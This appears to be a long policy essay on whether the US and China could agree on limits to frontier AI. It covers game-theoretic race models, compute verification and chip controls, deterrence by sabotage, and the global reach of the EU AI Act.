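The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a much less encouraging precedent for limits on the leading powers than for limits on other countries. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. It required the five to negotiate about disarmament in good faith, but the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s. Although China was one of the five, it long criticized the treaty as discriminatory and refused to join until 1992. A similar bargain on AI would favour export controls, secure storage and checks on customers. American and Chinese companies could comply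 with these and still build more powerful models.

This shared interest depends less on speculative beliefs than the other reasons for cooperation. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still worry about terrorists with a pathogen design. But the number of countries and companies that matter could grow. Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones that anyone can download, to approach the capabilities that only the leading laboratories had in September 2026. An agreement between two governments would then cover less of the danger, unless it also restricted what their companies could publish.

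### Why winning the race might not be worth it

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive advantage over all others. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing a mistake.

They reason that if superintelligence would let the United States disarm or dominate China, Chinese leaders who understand this have reason to sabotage the American project before it succeeds, and perhaps to attack its data centres. American leaders would have the same reason if China were ahead. The risk of war before either country builds superintelligence therefore rises with the advantage it would bring.

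A race also leaves less time for safety. A government that fears its rival is six months behind will be reluctant to spend a year checking whether it can control its own system. The winner may then build a system powerful enough to defeat any country, including its own. Even if its makers keep control of it, whoever commands it might use it to escape the authority of courts and voters at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game. If they are right, the main obstacle to common limits is mistrust, and inspections could remove much of it.

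The conclusion depends heavily on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would start a preventive war over superintelligence, because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both countries have nuclear weapons. But the same disbelief would lead policymakers to underestimate the danger of losing control. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of war would rise sharply if one country could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Leaders might therefore recognize the trap only when they had little time left to negotiate.

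Some researchers question how much a country would gain by winning the AI race. A rival might steal the winning system or find ways to protect its nuclear weapons from it, which would make both racing and preventive war less attractive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) rank the possible outcomes for a country, given the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation. Mutual restraint comes first, followed by racing alone, both countries racing, and holding back alone. Cooperation becomes realistic, they add, if the leading countries come to understand the risks, but that is a demanding condition.

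### How bad would losing control have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the argument mathematically. Two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A country that pauses is slower but can still win. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both countries lose an amount *C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

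Take two equally capable countries and set *C* at 4, so that a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good. Under one of the model's settings for technological uncertainty, a country that races against one that pauses wins about 82 percent of the time. Its average payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20. The same method gives the other payoffs, with A's first:

| *C* = 4 | B pauses | B races |
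|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

A does better to pause if B pauses, with a payoff of 0.50 rather than 0.20, and slightly better to race if B races. A should therefore pause if it thinks B is more than about 31 percent likely to pause, which requires only moderate trust in B.

Under these settings, a pause by both countries is stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Below that, racing is the better choice for both. Above roughly 8.9, each country would pause even if the other raced. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner has a smaller advantage over the loser. If that advantage is only 70 percent as large, the threshold for a stable pause falls to about 0.8.

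The result is more sensitive to the 15 percent figure. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. But those surveys covered the risk from AI in general, and the figure in the model should be the additional risk from racing. A leader who thinks racing carries a 1 percent risk and gives the same speed advantage should agree to a mutual pause only if the catastrophe is at least about 38 times as bad as winning is good. He might accept that ratio if he has human extinction in mind, but not if he imagines an expensive accident.

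The model also leaves out the policy that most developers prefer, which is to continue with more attention to safety. Its countries can only race or pause, and a pause removes all danger. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding this third option, though they expect it to be rational only under very specific conditions. Amodei wants something close to it, since he supports a slower pace but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The model can't show whether governments would choose a real limit if testing and incident warnings seemed to offer much of the safety while requiring them to give up far less.

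Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising. They cite opinion polls, open letters, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. Much of this evidence concerns the American public or Western experts and is little guide to what Chinese leaders believe. It also overstates the trend in Washington, where Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote his later statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Public alarm might still change American policy, as public anger over bank failures did in 1983, but by December 2026 it had not produced a federal limit on advanced AI.

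### What Chinese officials and experts have said

Chinese leaders have said for several years that AI needs international rules. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, states that AI should always remain under human control and supports a risk-based testing system. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A revised Chinese framework for AI safety, published that September, included preventing loss of control among its principles.

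Andrew Yao, one of China's most distinguished computer scientists, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai that called for verifiable international red lines for AI. A commentary published by Fudan University interpreted Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a conditional pause as requiring both the United States and China to take part. The commentary explains an American company's proposal. It isn't an official statement and doesn't commit China to anything.

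The official statements support tests, human oversight and new institutions more clearly than a ceiling on capability. Li also complained about chip shortages, and Chinese officials regularly present access to technology as part of good governance. China would have a strategic interest in slower American progress while its own developers were behind. That interest is compatible with sincere concern about safety, but it makes the statements weaker evidence of what China would accept if it were ahead.

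Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but some Chinese companies have announced that ambition. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who presented a plan for reaching superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. The government could restrain such a company if it chose to. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, though these rules mostly concern political content. If regulators made Alibaba delay a profitable model because they doubted anyone could control it, that would be much better evidence that China wants limits on capability.

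## The case that the leading AI powers have strategic reasons to defect

A Chinese regulator who wanted to delay Alibaba's most profitable model would have to tell her superiors what would happen if the Americans did not delay theirs. An American regulator would face the same question about China. People can believe that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe for both countries and still expect each government to break a common limit.

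*Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing before rejecting it. The case depends on the assumption that developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts at every kind of intellectual work. It also depends on the assumptions that whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else, so a country's security depends on who gets there first, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. If all this is true, a government that slows down alone risks its independence.

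Supporters of racing add that slowing down might do little for safety, because researchers may learn most about controlling AI by studying the most capable models, and may also use those models to do some of the research. If so, a limit on capability would delay safety research too. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

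### Relative gains

A relative gain is what a country gains compared with a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula: a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. Under this formula, a joint project that raised American capability by 3 and Chinese capability by 5 would reduce American security if ψ were greater than 0.6.

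- No rivalry (ψ = 0): the United States gains 3 and China gains 5
- Moderate rivalry (ψ = 0.5): the United States gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and China gains 5 − 1.5 = 3.5
- Complete rivalry (ψ = 1): the United States gains 3 − 5 = −2 and China gains 5 − 3 = 2

Under complete rivalry, the United States refuses a project that would have made it more capable. Any gain for one country is then an equal loss for the other, so no deal can benefit both.

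Bank regulators had much less reason to think this way. If London lost business to another financial centre, Britain lost jobs and tax revenue. In the 1980s, American banks complained most about competition from Japan, a military ally. A lead in AI, by contrast, might let a country automate much of its research and industry, and then turn its economic superiority into military superiority. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that countries could see another country's sole possession of powerful AI as a threat to their sovereignty, and might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

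The small number of countries involved also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when there are only two countries. When there are many, a country that refuses a good deal because a rival would gain more falls behind all the others that make deals. An agreement between two AI powers would be easier to negotiate and monitor than the twelve-country Basel Accord, but each power would have only one rival to compare itself with.

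Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe. But she said both also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

However, the formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has no term for catastrophe. The paper's conclusion that both countries will neglect safety depends on assuming that governments care more about falling behind now than about losing control later. A better test would include both dangers.

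### When racing pays

Suppose a country that races alone gains *g* and its rival loses *g*. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each country loses *C* in a catastrophe, which has probability *p*₁ if one country races, *p*₂ if both do, and zero if both accept a limit.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 0, 0 | −*g* − *p*₁*C*, *g* − *p*₁*C* |
| **A races** | *g* − *p*₁*C*, −*g* − *p*₁*C* | −*p*₂*C*, −*p*₂*C* |

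If B limits, A gets 0 by limiting too, so racing is better for A when *g* is greater than *p*₁*C*. If B races, A gets −*p*₂*C* by racing and −*g* − *p*₁*C* by limiting, so racing is better for A when *g* is greater than (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*C*.

Now let *g* be 10 and *C* be 100. These numbers and the probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | A races alone | Both race | A limits alone | Result |
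|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 | −10 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma: A races whatever B does |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −10 | −25 | −30 | Assurance game: A does best by copying B |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | −10 | −35 | −30 | A limits whatever B does |

The assurance game shows why a high risk of catastrophe may not stop a race. If both countries race, the chance of disaster is 25 percent, and both would much prefer a common limit. But if A stops alone, it reduces that chance by only 5 percentage points, so it gains 5 from the lower risk and loses 10 to its rival. A country deciding whether to stop alone should therefore consider how much its own decision would change the danger, rather than how large the total danger is.

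In this assurance game, A should limit if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do so. That threshold, which seems modest, assumes that falling behind is exactly as bad as getting ahead is good. Suppose getting ahead is still worth 10 but falling behind is worth −40, because the loser might have to obey the winner. A's payoff for limiting alone drops from −30 to −60, and A should limit only if it thinks B is at least 78 percent likely to do the same. So two governments that don't want to dominate each other might still race out of fear.

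With *p*₁ at 0.05 and *p*₂ at 0.20, each country wants to race only if the other does not. A country gets 5 if it races alone, −15 if it limits its AI while the other races, and −20 if both race. Each therefore has a reason to start early and make its project hard to cancel, hoping that the other will hold back.

### What the published models add

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which appeared as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions take time and effort. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

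Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is 0.2 ahead, and the teams are such bitter enemies that each considers losing as bad as a disaster. The leader can then choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving its rival a reason to take fewer precautions and overtake it. That level leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If losing were only half as bad, the leader could choose a level of 0.4. In general, the highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity, which measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster, up to a maximum of 1.

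This model leaves out the main reason for restraint because it assumes that a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues deliberately changed that assumption in their model. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also lets a catastrophe be worse than losing. It finds that a mutual pause is stable if the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of winning. If *k* is 9, a probability above 10 percent is enough, and if *k* is 99, a probability above 1 percent is enough. One reader replied that a leader who expected superintelligence to extend her own life might value winning much more than her country should.

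Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Tan considers a race already under way, in which someone will deploy AGI whatever the other country does. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a country compares racing with holding back. In the game above, this is the case where *p*₂ equals *p*₁. Racing against a racer is then the better choice whenever *g* is above zero, whether *C* is 100 or 100,000.

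The essay is about whether a country would break a mutual pause, while Tan's model is about whether a country would stop when its rival is going ahead. Both can be right in the assurance game. Tan's result also depends on the follower being unable to reduce the danger by holding back. If a close race makes both countries skimp on safety, as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, *p*₂ is higher than *p*₁ and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

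Tan also describes a "saviour premium", a country's extra reason to race if it thinks its own developers are more careful than its rival's. Suppose American officials think an American project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese project has a 20 percent chance. If *C* is 100, beating China is worth 10 in avoided harm, on top of any strategic gain. Chinese officials may believe the reverse, in which case greater fear of catastrophe makes both countries race harder.

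*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025) offers a simpler test. Suppose being first to AGI is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. A country that speeds up while its rival doesn't raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared risk from speeding up lowers each country's expected value by less than 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is greater than 16, restraint by both is stable, but so is a race, because the model assumes that the loss is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

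Researchers disagree about whether it helps when rivals know more about each other. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, compares countries' safety choices under different information and examines how much depends on a small lead being decisive. Abraham and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing what countries know can promote cooperation. In a related 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, countries can learn more about a risky technology by waiting.

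In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), secrecy makes it harder for AI competitors to slow down. The paper models two companies that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety knowledge advances at a slower, steady pace. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If the risk of moving ahead of safety knowledge is low, the companies can't sustain a slower pace. If it is high, racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, but if each company can hide its progress before deploying it, a slower pace may survive only when that delay is short.

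These findings are compatible because knowing more about a rival has two effects. It shows a country how close the race is, which may frighten it into neglecting safety, but it also lets the country check whether the rival is keeping an agreement. Inspectors would therefore do more good if they could confirm that a country was obeying a limit without revealing how advanced its models were.

In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI may arrive in any round, and cooperation becomes harder as its arrival becomes more likely. Suppose the shared risk reduces payoffs by 10, so that speeding up alone yields 16 − 10 = 6 in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, restraint survives as long as it yields about 0.67 more than speeding up in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to yield 6 more. Restraint is therefore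 easiest to sustain when AGI is far away, provided that it yields more than speeding up in the meantime, which the market for AI gives little reason to expect.

### Buyers pay for capability

Lenders charge thinly capitalized banks more, but people who buy AI mostly pay for what it can do. Suppose a company can choose between a model that completes 80 of every 100 tasks and a more restricted one that completes 70. If each task is worth $50, choosing the restricted model costs the company $500 per 100 tasks. Everyone shares the benefit of any reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe, so the company gets almost none of that benefit. The market pressure that spread capital rules could therefore work against limits on AI, because a country with laxer rules might attract customers instead of losing them.

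Customers do care about harm to themselves, though. If the more capable model also deletes files or leaks data once in every 1,000 tasks, causing $10,000 of damage each time, that costs the company an average of $1,000 per 100 tasks. The restricted model is then the better choice. An insurer that covers such losses could charge less to companies that use reliable models, which would give developers in both countries a reason to meet a common standard.

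This pressure would probably improve reliability and security without limiting capability. A developer can respond to such customers by making a very capable model less likely to delete files, and may then sell more of it. Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices, and none exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Tan calculates that legal liability could remove the incentive to deploy too early if it reached twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, but concedes that courts could not enforce it after an existential disaster. No developer could pay such a sum. A government that wants a model for its own armed forces also does not need an insurer's approval.

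### Neither country gains by going first

Simmons's theory begins with a dominant market that benefits from its own rule even if no one else adopts it. In the AI game, a country is in that position only if limiting is better for it than racing when the other country races, as with *p*₁ at 0.20 and *p*₂ at 0.35. There is little sign that either government sees its position this way. Even Amodei, who wants a slower pace, warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger American national security, according to ABC News.

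Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that month that they were slowing down somewhat. But a company can reverse such a decision in a day, so it involves much less sacrifice than a law that binds every developer in the country.

The leading country may have more room to pause first than it thinks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) considers a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader could therefore pause for a few months to see whether its rival would do the same. These figures are assumptions, not estimates of China's real position, and a leader that stayed slow for long enough would still lose its lead.

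If the leader pauses, the weaker country may race, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion" in their model. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries paused. Under one of the model's settings, racing against a paused leader raises the weaker country's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The weaker country will then pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, compared with 1.6 times for two equally capable countries. The leader in this example would pause even against a racing rival if it put the figure above about 1.4. If both countries put it at 2, the leader would pause and the weaker country would take the opportunity to race, whereas American restraint on bank capital gave other countries a reason to copy it.

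### Breaches that are hard to see

The nearest equivalent to a bank's capital ratio has been the amount of computation used to train a model. Training a large model takes many expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so a limit on computation seemed fairly easy to check.

In December 2026, Anthropic stated that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law. A rule that covered only models above that threshold would have missed them.

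Lowering the threshold would help only for a while, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires. If they cut it by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations this year would take 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. The two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and it would cover more and more harmless models. The Basel Committee, by contrast, was able to keep its 8 percent minimum for decades, though it changed how banks calculated the ratio.

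Governments could limit capability directly, but inspectors would then need access to unreleased models and would have to trust that developers had shown them everything. Controlling the total supply of computing power may work better than setting a threshold for each model, because developers need computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run.

Researchers have proposed several ways to check how countries use their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests connecting chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, the chips could then run existing models but not train large new ones. The paper describes verification research as nascent and predicts that some data centres would need inspectors on site all the time until the technology matures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted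 Processors* (2026) presents a method for collecting evidence of what a declared group of chips has done, but does not address undeclared chips.

Hidden data centres are the harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports evidence that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though that figure comes from a single analysis. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, such a facility could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine and a half months. A facility half that size, which might escape detection, could complete 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the same time. As algorithms improve, that could become enough to train a model near the frontier. *How to Catch a GPU* also acknowledges that researchers have paid too little attention to deliberate concealment, and it does not explain how the United States and China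 would check each other's enforcement.

Imperfect inspections can deter cheating. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 to an open race. If inspectors catch a cheating country with probability *d*, and the other country then resumes racing, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*d* on average. That falls below 2.5 once *d* exceeds about 32 percent. But inspections at that threshold would still miss about 68 percent of attempts, and a government that fears for its independence may demand a much higher detection rate.

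Inspectors would also have less and less time to detect a secret project. Countries in Gan's model keep adding chips during a pause, so a project that starts later advances faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the countries are willing to pay. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up within 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original cost.

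The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. If finishing first were what mattered, a follower that cheated would still lose in Gan's main example. But it is plausible that a pause on new models becomes easier to break every month if both countries can keep accumulating chips. Joint safety research would help by making cooperation more valuable, and in the example it extends the agreement to about 25 months. The design of the agreement also matters, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging each design by how much it would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race.

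### Could the threat of sabotage replace trust?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries can deter one another from racing without trusting one another, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A country that saw its rival trying to build superintelligence could secretly sabotage the project, launch cyberattacks against it or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If both countries expected this, neither would gain much by starting.

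To deter racing, sabotage has to do more than make projects fail. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 5. If the rival can stop 60 percent of such projects and the racing country loses nothing when a project is stopped, racing still has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 = 2. That value falls below zero only if the country loses more than about 3.3 from a stopped project. Losing its data centres might be that damaging, but a country that wants to deter racing this way has to threaten serious damage, and its rival may retaliate.

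Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves more study but would probably be temporary. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. Developers may also protect their projects so well against hackers that missiles become the only credible threat. A government could then attack a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

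Deterrence also requires each country to find the other's project before it succeeds, so it needs much of the same information as an inspection system. Inspectors might supply that information more safely than spies, since an accused country could disprove the suspicion by opening its data centre. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

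## Whether other countries would follow limits set by the leading AI powers

If the United States and China agreed on limits, other countries, including Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates, would have to decide whether to adopt them. Much would depend on whether the rules covered products or development. Product rules apply to what companies sell in a market, such as a requirement to label AI-generated images, while development limits apply to what companies may build, even if they never sell it. A government can enforce product rules in a large market by excluding sellers who break them, but to enforce development limits it has to influence what happens in other countries' data centres.

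### Product rules and the Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the European Union's ability to shape companies' conduct around the world without any agreement from other governments. Her 2020 book of that name gives five conditions for it:

- The market is so large that companies won't give it up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and legal power to enforce their rules.
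- They choose stricter rules than other countries do, so a company that meets theirs usually meets the others too.
- The rules protect people who can't easily move, such as consumers. Investors can take their money elsewhere.
- Companies find it cheaper to make one version for the whole world than several.

Simmons's theory includes market size, and Bach and Newman added regulatory capacity. Drezner's account of large markets includes the cost of making several versions of a product. Bradford calls it the de facto effect when companies follow one market's rule worldwide. A de jure effect follows if other governments copy the rule, often because companies that already meet it ask them to.

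*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that Bradford treats companies' worldwide compliance with European rules as evidence that European values deserve to prevail. This criticism may or may not be fair to her, but a company that sells one version of its product everywhere to save money does not endorse those rules by doing so.

AI models meet the last condition for only some rules. Training a model is expensive, but adding a label or a filter for one country is cheap. Suppose a developer earns 8 a year in Europe and can apply a European rule worldwide, make a separate European version or leave the European market. The costs below are invented.

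| European rule | Cost of applying it worldwide | Cost of a separate European version | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 1 | 10 | Apply it worldwide |
| Visible labels on AI-generated images | 1 | 0.2 | Label images only in Europe |
| Permission from everyone whose work trained the model | 30 | 10 | Leave Europe |
| A ceiling on capability | 30 | 3 | Sell an older model in Europe |

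A ceiling on the capability of models sold in Europe would deprive Europeans of the best models without slowing development elsewhere. A product rule can spread good testing practices, but it is a poor way to limit how capable models become.

### What the EU's AI Act has changed

In 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of it would have both de facto and de jure effects abroad. They thought a de facto effect was most likely at large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. They also expected the Act to influence other countries by offering the first detailed definition of trustworthy AI.

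The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| August 2025 | Documentation, copyright and safety duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and rules on identifying chatbots and labelling deepfakes |
| December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
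| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products |

The EU set the last two dates when it postponed the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026. The same package of amendments added the December ban, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who wanted the EU to reduce the burden on companies, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Even so, the delay means nobody can test Siegmann and Anderljung's most specific prediction until the end of 2027.

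The European Commission can now enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models by evaluating a model, restricting access to it and fining its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

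There is little evidence so far that the EU's AI Act has changed models outside Europe. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face and found that developers rarely refer to the Act there, and that some who do claim it doesn't apply to their model. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the Act in its privacy documents, while developers generally still used the vocabulary of the EU's older data protection law. Neither finding is conclusive, because a company can test its models more carefully without citing the law that made it do so, and privacy policies don't usually describe such tests.

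The AI Act's influence outside the EU is also easy to overstate. Large developers publish safety frameworks that apply to their models everywhere, and the Act requires something similar. But 16 companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the Act was in force. The Act's effect on labelling is also hard to isolate. More than 180 organizations have signed the EU's voluntary code on transparency, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). One of them, OpenAI, now adds an invisible watermark to audio as well as images. But China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, so a developer with worldwide ambitions had more than one reason to build the technology.

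Some companies have treated Europe as a separate market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also points to data protection rules as a cause of later releases there. In such cases Europeans get the same model late or not at all, and customers elsewhere see no change.

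Governments have not closely copied the EU's AI Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also imposes more duties on riskier uses, but it has no list of banned practices and its fines are far smaller than the EU's.

The EU's AI Act may cover some models that companies never sell. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume such models are exempt. But regulators have to know about a model before they can apply the Act to it. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post.

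### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to spread development rules in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They would create an International AI Organization that judges whole jurisdictions and leaves the supervision of companies to governments. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
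2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organization examines whether the government's laws and enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the jurisdiction if they do.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain AI, or were made with it, from countries that are not certified.
5. They also refuse to sell those countries the inputs for AI, such as specialized chips.

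Certification could require a country to apply both bans. A member that kept trading with an outsider would then risk losing its own access, which would make it harder for members to leave enforcement to others.

Aviation is one model. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks how well governments oversee their airlines, and national authorities can act when that oversight is poor. The United States carries out its own assessments against the same standards. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to American cities until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The airlines may have been safe, but they were restricted because of their government's failings, which gave them a strong reason to demand reform.

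The other main model is FATF, with its peer reviews and public lists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that money laundering rules work through banks, whereas a developer that owns its chips may not need any intermediary. A cloud computing company can check its customers as a bank does, but those checks don't cover a developer using its own data centre.

Suppose a country earns 6 a year by hosting developers who want to avoid the limits. It loses 3 if certified countries refuse its AI products and 5 if they withhold chips.

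- Loss from both bans: 3 + 5 = 8, so the country joins
- Loss if another supplier's chips replace three-fifths of what it would otherwise lose: 3 + 2 = 5, so it stays out

The ban on products would probably be weaker than withholding advanced chips, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car part. Chips are easier to withhold because few companies can make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date so quickly that a country can't stockpile enough to stay near the frontier.

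Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met common safety rules. He expects governments with strict rules to support it because they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes cutting violators off from chip design software and updates.

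Both certification and the chip agreement need a standard that the main suppliers accept. Trager's plan leaves out military AI. That exception would matter little for Belgium, but the leading AI powers could move their most dangerous projects into military programs. Countries expected to follow the limits would then have good reason to ask why they should obey them.

### Do chip controls enforce a rule or preserve a lead?

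The United States already uses chips as leverage, though not to enforce a common safety rule. It has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. In early November 2026, American law still did not prevent Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries, and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

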